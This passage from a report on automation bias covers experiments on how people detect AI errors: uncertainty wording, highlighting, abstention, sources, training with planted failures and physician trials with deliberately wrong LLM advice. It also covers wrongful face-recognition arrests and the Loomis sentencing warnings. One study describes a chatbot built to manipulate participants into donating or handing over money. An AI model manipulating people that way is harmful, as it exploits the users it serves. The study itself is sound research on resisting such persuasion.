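The personal wording may have worked better because people interpreted it differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed doubt, 21 percent of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the system, compared with 7 percent of the group that saw impersonal wording. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. However, first-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future, which could matter where they already use a good system too little.

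### Highlighting uncertain words

Highlighting is meant to direct attention to the doubtful part of an answer. In the experiment with law-school questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues showed one group advice with words highlighted in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37 percent, and in pink if the probability was below about 61 percent.

On the logic questions, acceptance of bad advice fell significantly, from 56 to 38 percent. Acceptance of good advice fell nearly as much, from 66 to 52 percent, though that drop was not significant. Sensitivity (d′) rose only slightly, from about 0.3 to 0.4. With the jars, the share of people who adopted good advice almost exactly fell from 47 to 30 percent. Both results look mainly like a skepticism effect. The group also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw no highlights did, and spent longer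 on it.

The main weakness was probably that the highlighting relied on word probabilities. A low probability for a word often means that the model could have phrased the sentence differently, so it is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true. Bo and colleagues call their method naive and point to earlier work that highlighted the passages people were likely to edit. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of highlighting than against highlighting in general. Participants also had no training in reading the colours.

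### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Some developers want AI systems to withhold advice when it is likely to be poor. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's use of the advice that remains. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's response. One group always received advice. The other read that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and saw "No advice available" for two decisions in the middle, which the researchers picked at random. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

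Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest, 53 percent accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38 percent if it had always given advice. Among the other participants, 68 percent accepted it with abstention and 73 percent without, but this difference was not significant. The contrast between confident and less confident users was significant.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among confident users. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. When the AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 percent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another, and confident users reported less mental effort with abstention. But the paper estimates that lower effort explains only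 about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance.

The two groups also differed in how often the AI disagreed with them. When one group saw no advice, the other saw a recommendation to switch to a different but equally good option, even if the person's choice was already good. Confident users may have found this tiresome, but the frequency of disagreement did not predict how much advice they later accepted.

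This experiment used only sound advice, so it cannot show whether abstention makes people accept more bad advice. It does show that the same policy can make some users more receptive and perhaps others less so, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

### Whether unflagged answers gain undeserved trust

If a system flags some answers, users may assume that it has checked the rest. This could cancel the benefit of a poor signal. In the example above, an overseer reassured by the lack of a flag might accept 98 percent of the unflagged right outputs and 90 percent of the unflagged wrong ones. The overseer would then accept 8.1 wrong outputs in total, slightly more than with no signal.

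None of these experiments set out to test whether showing doubt about some answers makes people trust the others more, but several offer indirect evidence. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw no doubt agreed with 81 percent of the AI's answers. People who sometimes saw doubt agreed with 80 percent of the unflagged answers if the wording was first-person and 85 percent if it was impersonal. The 85 percent may reflect some extra trust, but the added agreement seems to have been with right answers, since agreement with unflagged wrong answers was 67 percent in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no doubt. The researchers did not test these differences, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of several points.

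The abstention experiment is less reassuring because confident users accepted more of the remaining advice, even though the AI had abstained at random and they had no reason to think the rest was better. They did not rate their confidence in that advice significantly higher, which counts against the idea that selectivity made it seem more credible. But if some of the advice had been wrong, accepting more of it could have led to more errors.

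Numerical scores can also mislead. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty score, but the researchers balanced the scores against correctness, so verdicts with high scores were no more likely to be right than those with low scores. People nevertheless used 63 percent of the verdicts with high scores and 47 percent of those with low ones. Because every verdict had a score, the experiment cannot show whether high scores added trust or low scores reduced it.

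### Sources, explanations and visible contradictions

People who can find an AI's error themselves do not depend on the AI to signal it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead researcher, tested explanations of the answer and links to sources, both of which might make checking easier. Each of 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictional AI that was right half the time. The table shows how often they submitted the AI's answer.

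| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| **Sources** | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, while sources improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by about half a unit of d′. With sources alone, people accepted fewer of the wrong answers and more of the right ones.

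Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but opened none. People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the links may explain only part of this difference. Most people who clicked still answered incorrectly. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users cannot take for granted. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources might only make an answer look more trustworthy.

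Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 70 percent of the wrong answers that came with such explanations, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. So a visible sign of error helped, but most people missed or ignored it. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether a contradiction would also have led people to reject right answers.

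### Evidence on the same screen

Far more people looked at the evidence in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. Each verdict came with two documents that opened in the same window. 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0.

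The type of explanation made no significant difference to these choices. One group read reasons for the AI's verdict, another read reasons for its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the score. All three had a d′ of about 1.0. But 83 percent of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that read one. Explanations can therefore replace checking, which is harmful when the explanation is unsound.

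The experiment does not establish that showing evidence on the screen solves the problem of unopened links, because it had no group without evidence. Its instructions also described the documents as reasonably reliable, and participants could choose "do more research" without penalty, whereas every further check takes up a busy overseer's time. Comparing the two experiments suggests that convenience matters a good deal, but their tasks also differed.

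### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to encourage checking is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A disagreement then alerts them to a possible error, even if the AI expresses no uncertainty. This method cannot reveal errors that the person and the AI share. People may also stick with their first answer when it is wrong. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, participants adopted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer.

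Everyone in the experiments on highlighting and abstention answered before seeing the advice, so neither experiment can show what effect answering first has. Bo and colleagues chose this procedure because they thought paid volunteers would otherwise have little reason to engage with the questions. It did not prevent overreliance, since participants still accepted bad advice on the logic questions 56 percent of the time. Across all groups, accuracy on those questions rose from 36 percent before the advice to 46 percent after it. It would have reached 62 percent if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

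In a stronger version, Bo and colleagues showed one group the AI's reasoning without its final recommendation, so people had to work out the answer themselves. On the logic questions, acceptance of bad advice fell from 56 to 37 percent and acceptance of good advice from 66 to 58 percent. This suggests people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but the improvement in the ratio between the two rates was not significant. With the jars, people had to do the last step of the arithmetic, and only 45 percent moved more than halfway toward the advice, whether it was good or bad. The extra work seems to have discouraged people from using the advice but not helped them judge it.

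## Trials of training for people who use automated advice

Employers can also train overseers beforehand by teaching them about automation bias or how the system works, or by letting them practise with a system that sometimes fails. The evidence is strongest for practice with failures, but it comes from small experiments with students, who learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had met. In a trial with physicians, wrong advice from a language model lowered diagnostic scores even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

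### Wrong directives and missed events

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in simplified flight simulations. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive from an automated aid, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A warning to doubt the aid's outputs applies more naturally to commission errors, because in an omission error there is no output to doubt.

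In one experiment, 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong directives. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

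These students had received a general warning, and on average they thought that 18 percent of the aid's directives were wrong, three times the true figure. They still followed most of the wrong ones. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors.

### Teaching people about automation bias

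Skitka's next experiment varied the training given to 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. All were again told that the aid could fail and the instruments could not. One group was told that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they *must*. A third group was also told to check every directive, and was taught that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

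| Training | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| **Could check** | 3.84 |
| **Must check** | 3.31 |
| **Taught about automation bias** | 2.59 |

The lesson on automation bias cut commission errors from 64 to 43 percent of opportunities. With 32 crews in each group, the reduction of 1.25 errors has a margin of error of about 0.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Skitka also reports that crews given the lesson made fewer errors than crews told they must check. That difference was 0.7 errors, but the published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of about 0.9, so it is less certain that explaining the bias helped more than the order to check alone.

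This is the closest test here of the awareness that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, and its results are fairly encouraging. The training groups' results cover only errors, so they don't show directly whether sensitivity (d′) rose. If crews in every group followed correct directives about 94 percent of the time, as the students in the first experiment did, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. That would be a large gain, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the gauges were on the same screen as the directive, could be read at a glance and were never wrong.

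Neither the training, nor a co-pilot, nor the word "Verify" beside each directive significantly reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The co-pilot and the prompt did not reduce commission errors either. In their journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise report that training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

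### Practising with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether trainees need to see the aid fail. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and excluded one who did not follow instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students first learned to find and fix faults by hand in a four-hour session.

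In a second session, the students learned to use the aid. The researchers told everyone that it could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure, through feedback, that they noticed. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

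| | Told that the aid could fail | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlooked the first missed fault** | 80% | 18% |
| **Overlooked the second missed fault** | 22% | 18% |

While the aid reported nothing wrong, the students who had practised with missed alarms also looked at the system's readings more often, 19 times a minute compared with 14. So practice reduced omission errors, which none of Skitka's lessons had done. The groups were tiny, but a gap of 62 points at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance.

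By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had caught up. One real failure seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training. Practice therefore may not make overseers better than experience would in the long run, but it lets them encounter their first failure where it does no damage, rather than at work, where it could be a missed tumour.

The practice did not help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The comparison is not quite fair, because both groups had experienced two missed alarms by then. But the groups had also checked the aid's earlier diagnoses equally thoroughly, looking at about 60 percent of the relevant readings. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse.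 Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent.

Bahner and colleagues consider this specificity partly a good sign, because the students did not distrust the whole aid after one part failed. In the terms used for warnings, they avoided a skepticism effect. But it also means that training has to include a failure of each function that overseers will rely on.

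About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had checked every reading that could have shown the diagnosis to be wrong, but they did not use that evidence, much like the jurors who knew that a disguise causes mistakes and ignored the robber's hat. The rest had checked too little. On the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had checked 49 percent.

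Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of the automation, arises when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias is consistent with the experiments, since Skitka's best-trained crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. But it would be misleading to conclude that training does nothing. Manzey's own 2008 experiment with Bahner concluded that experiencing failures in training was an effective countermeasure, and this kind of training differs from "simple practice" with an aid that works.

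*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, helps explain the difference. The researchers varied how long people had worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that failures affected trust and checking more than correct advice did. An overseer who practises only on correct outputs may learn mainly that checking is unnecessary.

### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

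*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best-known recent trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants were physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and another 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings they cited for and against each one, for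 their final choice and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| **Correct top diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

Wrong advice lowered the physicians' scores even though they had received twenty hours of training, part of it on critical evaluation. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

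The trial cannot show that the training was useless, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Measuring the training's effect would have required randomly assigning physicians to receive it or go without.

The trial also had no group without advice. In the altered cases, one group received wrong advice while the other received good advice, so some of the 14-point gap may come from missing the help of good advice rather than from being misled. An earlier trial by the same research group gives a rough idea of how much good advice helps. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians, also trained in using language models, who diagnosed up to six cases with or without access to one. Those with access scored 71.4 percent and those without it 42.6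 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2).

If the errors in the later trial lowered scores only in the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points in each, almost exactly what access to a language model had added in the earlier trial. So the wrong advice may have left physicians roughly where they would have been with no advice. The comparison is loose because the participants differed and the cases may have too, but it casts doubt on attributing the whole 14-point loss to automation bias. On the same assumption, physicians still chose the correct diagnosis in about 62 percent of the altered cases, so they were far from accepting all the wrong advice.

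The earlier trial also suggests underreliance, because the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Better prompts may explain some of that gap, but trained physicians seem to have failed to use good advice in that trial and followed bad advice in the other, as people would if they had limited ability to tell good advice from bad. More distrust of advice in general would have made the underreliance worse.

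The contrast between the 27.5-point benefit in Pakistan and the result of a 2024 US trial is weak evidence that training helps people use good advice, because neither trial varied the training. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the US trial, whose 50 physicians were chosen for their medical specialty, not for any training in AI. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the American physicians without a model already scored far higher than those in Pakistan, so the US group had less room to improve.

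In a third trial, the group in Pakistan added a display to the training (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 physicians who had received AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings averaged the results of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

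So a signal attached to each case could produce some of the improvement that training had not. The trial does not show which of the two cues worked. An average score also does not show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong recommendations, accepted more of the right ones, or both.

### Skill at the task itself

Medical knowledge may protect physicians from overreliance better than knowledge about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

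| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderate** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **High** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred in over half of the cases. Their higher sensitivity came from years of reading mammograms, though other differences between the groups may also have contributed, since nobody can assign radiologists to twenty years of practice. The warm-up probably made all three groups too trusting, because it resembled the practice that Bahner and colleagues gave to students whose aid never failed.

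Medical students have less of this knowledge to draw on. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so the researchers concluded that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

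That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the ratings. The students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had improved their answers, so a student whose answer got worse could still have given an accurate rating. The 26 students whose accuracy fell are better evidence that a lecture is not enough, although this study, too, had no group without the lecture.

### Trials that randomise the lesson

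Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, assigned 274 US adults to either an interactive lesson on how developers train language models or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the lesson, participants acted as a model by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the response that would earn the higher reward, while an on-screen score rose or fell. The examples included stereotypes and manipulative messages.

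Afterwards, a chatbot tried to influence each participant. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money without giving a reason, or recommended certain hotels. People who had taken the lesson had 42 percent lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted (odds ratio 0.58, 95% CI 0.34 to 0.99). They also rated their own knowledge of AI higher. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

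The lesson therefore changed behaviour without changing trust any more than the video did, which is the opposite of the second prediction from the courtroom research. But persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the harmless ones, and giving to a charity is not a mistake. This looks more like a skepticism effect than better judgement. Fan and colleagues see a sign in the amounts paid that people could tell the requests apart. Among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). However, these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the lesson also affected who was being compared. The experiment is good evidence that a lesson on how models work can make people harder to persuade, but it provides little evidence about whether they can spot a wrong answer.

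*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop could change how middle-school students used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends that schools teach students how to question and regulate their use of AI, as well as how AI works. It also recommends that schools judge these lessons by what students do as well as by what they report about themselves. Both recommendations would also suit employers.

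Most lectures don't include feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each round and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. There was no sign that correct advice was more convincing in itself than wrong advice, so they seem to have learned from the feedback and not from flaws in the answers. To adjust to a consistently wrong adviser, people only need to become less willing to accept its advice. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, the same feedback would teach people to accept nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. The researchers also note that outside the laboratory feedback may come late, as with financial advice, or never.

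Even when feedback is prompt, it may not change people's decisions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways it can fail: people do not change their reported belief about the AI, they change it too little, or they change it but keep relying on the AI as before. A trainer who measures only people's beliefs about the AI after a course will miss the third failure.

### Which training the evidence favours

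After a lecture on how language models work, listeners must apply it to particular cases themselves. Jurors must do the same with expert testimony on memory, which had mixed results. There is even less evidence on lessons about AI, because the physicians' course had no comparison group and the one randomised lesson measured persuasion. There is not yet good reason to expect such lessons alone to improve error detection.

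Lessons on automation bias have somewhat better support, from Skitka's flight simulation. They seem most promising where overseers tend to skip a quick, reliable check, as Skitka's students did.

The evidence best supports having overseers practise on the kinds of task they will do, with planted failures followed by feedback. The closest courtroom success, the I-I-Eye slides, taught a procedure as well as facts, and Bahner and colleagues' students also needed a procedure. Some of those students gathered all the evidence against a wrong diagnosis but still followed the diagnosis, so trainees should practise interpreting checks as well as making them.

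Planting failures has a drawback that the experiments did not measure. Trainees need to see several errors in a short time, so the practice system must fail more often than the real one. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, checking was worthwhile only when an error was worse than having to do 200 checks. If the practice system is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking is worthwhile when an error is worse than having to do ten. Trainees who carry the habit of frequent checking into the job will check far too much, or will give up checking when they find no errors. Trainers can reduce the problem by stating the real error rate and by using the practice to teach trainees to recognise errors, a skill that stays useful at any error rate.

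Language models also fail in more ways than a spacecraft's alarm does. If people learn only to catch the kind of failure they practiced on, as Bahner and colleagues' students did, practice with invented citations will not protect them from bad reasoning or from an important fact that the model left out. Missing such a fact is an omission error, the kind that lessons and reminders did least to prevent. A better test could use Qazi and colleagues' existing cases and marking scheme. It would need one group of physicians who do not take the 20-hour course, and another that spends some of those hours diagnosing cases with planted errors and omissions, then learns which ones they missed.

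## How warnings have fared in actual use

Police officers, judges and lawyers have received written cautions about automated results, and court files record some of what they did next. These cases have no control group, so they seldom show what someone would have done without the caution. But they show what can happen to a warning when a result passes from one office to another, which the experiments on warnings did not test.

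### The arrest of Robert Williams

Police face recognition compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. A detective submitted a blurry still from the security video for a search, and the Michigan State Police sent back an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, who was not the thief. The American Civil Liberties Union later sued on his behalf, and the details here come mostly from its *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives his side.

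The match report warned in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification and "IS NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO ARREST", with "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" highlighted in red. It also called for further investigation. The report did not include a similarity score or the other possible matches.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case two months later and looked for more evidence. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the shop did not want its employees to appear in court, so Bussa arranged for a security contractor, who had only watched the video, to look at six photographs. She picked Williams. Bussa asked for a warrant the same day, writing that face recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, he did not mention that the still was blurry or that the contractor had never seen the thief. In January 2020 the police arrested Williams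 outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for thirty hours, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

The warning didn't specify what kind of additional evidence Bussa needed, and a photo lineup looked like more evidence. The magistrate who approved the arrest had only Bussa's word "hit" to rely on, which conveyed the opposite of the warning.

### How a machine's error becomes a witness's error

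The lineup could not provide much independent support for the match. Face recognition picks out people who look like the culprit, so an innocent person it selects is probably a lookalike. The police then add fillers whom the software did not select, so a witness who chooses the face closest to the culprit's will tend to choose the software's suspect.

In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, the psychologist Kovera (2023) analysed the Williams lineup for Williams's lawyers. She cites an experiment in which people compared a person standing in front of them with ten photographs. If the person's photograph was among the ten, 67 percent picked it, but 38 percent picked someone else's if it was not.

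The table gives a rough idea of how much a lineup adds, by showing the chance that a suspect is guilty after a witness picks him. In the middle column, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so he attracts a tenth of the wrong picks. In the last column, he attracts all of them.

| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a pick, ordinary innocent suspect | After a pick, lookalike innocent suspect |
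|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 95% | 64% |
| **10%** | 66% | 16% |

The last column is the extreme case, but it shows why a pick that would normally be strong evidence can mean little after a face recognition search. The lower row is relevant because, as Kovera points out, only the match linked Williams to the theft. The search covered a huge database of licence photos, nearly all of innocent people.

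Other features of the lineup made it less reliable. The contractor had a still from the video in front of her, so she was matching pictures rather than remembering a face. Bussa, who knew which photograph showed the suspect, stayed in the room. The contractor took seven minutes to choose, whereas accurate witnesses tend to decide within seconds.

She had also heard beforehand that face recognition had found a suspect, although Kovera and the complaint disagree about which detective told her. Another detective warned her that the culprit might not be in the photographs. But Kovera cites research showing that this warning works less well if someone has already suggested that the culprit is in the photographs. Such a suggestion also makes witnesses more confident, including when they are wrong.

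### From a caution to binding rules

Detroit adopted its own written caution in 2019. The policy, quoted in a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, said a match was an investigative lead and "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". In February 2023 Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and photo lineup.

In June 2024 Detroit settled the Williams case. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 without admitting liability, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), keeps the general caution and adds a more targeted one. Match reports must now explain that errors are more likely when the lighting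 is poor or the face is turned or partly hidden, and that every match is false if the culprit's photo is not in the database. The examiner must also list the flaws in the particular picture, which is closer to an uncertainty display than the general caution is.

The settlement also bars officers from putting someone in a lineup because of a match alone and from requesting a warrant on the basis of a match plus a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each match, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) adds that two supervisors must sign off before a detective seeks a warrant. Nobody may tell a witness about the match. The penalty for breaking the face recognition policy is dismissal, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

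These rules would have stopped the Williams investigation at several points. Officers may now search only for suspects in violent crimes or serious home invasions, which excludes shoplifting. Examiners must also disclose whether the database holds other photographs of the same person. The state had a newer licence photo of Williams that had not come up as a likely match. This suggested an error, but the old report did not mention it.

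None of the publicly known wrongful arrests since June 2024 took place in Detroit. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such cases can take years to surface and the rules also reduce the number of searches. The agreement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed matches between 2017 and August 2023. Repeating that audit for later years would be a better test.

### Warnings that get lost on the way

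The Jacksonville Beach police in Florida had a written policy that face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads". In 2023, a sergeant at another agency ran a search to help them find a man who had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the sergeant reported Robert Dillon as "a 93% match on facial features", apparently without adding any caution. The figure measures how similar two images are on the software's own scale, not the chance that they show the same person. An officer who takes it for a probability will think the risk of error is only 7 percent.

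The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Her confidence was weaker evidence than it would normally be at a first lineup, because a computer had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the culprit. The manager had also said the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The investigating officer had licence-plate cameras checked for Dillon's vehicles and found none in the area. The complaint alleges that the officer left all this out of his warrant application. If so, he had done a useful check and ignored the result, as some of the trainees on the simulated spacecraft did. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

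In another case, some officers may not have known that a machine was involved. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, write that a bank investigator looking into frauds in Maryland emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail. A warning about face recognition could not have helped any officers who thought a person had identified her.

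### Counting wrongful arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 that June. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the falsely matched person from a set of photographs. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, so the total is at least 16.

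The true number is probably higher. The AI Incident Database, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7 percent of the defendants learned that the police had used face recognition, so the rest had little chance to challenge the match.

The count also leaves out cases where the warning worked. If an officer reads the caution, checks an alibi and drops the lead, there is no arrest and no lawsuit. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the 16 wrongful arrests do not give a failure rate for the warning. They do show that a prominent caution, repeated in department policies, was not enough to prevent serious errors.

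Courts have begun to give the caution legal force. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that he had relied on a match alone although his department's policy treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) describes a similar suit by a woman who spent six months in jail after she was arrested at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota.

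The Kentucky ruling may encourage officers to look for corroboration, but it does not define corroboration. In the Williams and Dillon cases, the police had a lineup identification, which an officer could call corroboration. Detroit's rule removes that ambiguity, and Indiana has passed a similar rule.

### Written cautions for sentencing judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings for a more expert audience, judges. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges related to a drive-by shooting. His presentence report, which gives a judge background on the defendant, included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned Loomis's high scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that using them was unfair because the company kept its formula secret.

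The court upheld the sentence but ruled that any presentence report with COMPAS scores must tell the judge that:

- the company has treated its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how the program weighs each factor;
- the scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
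- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

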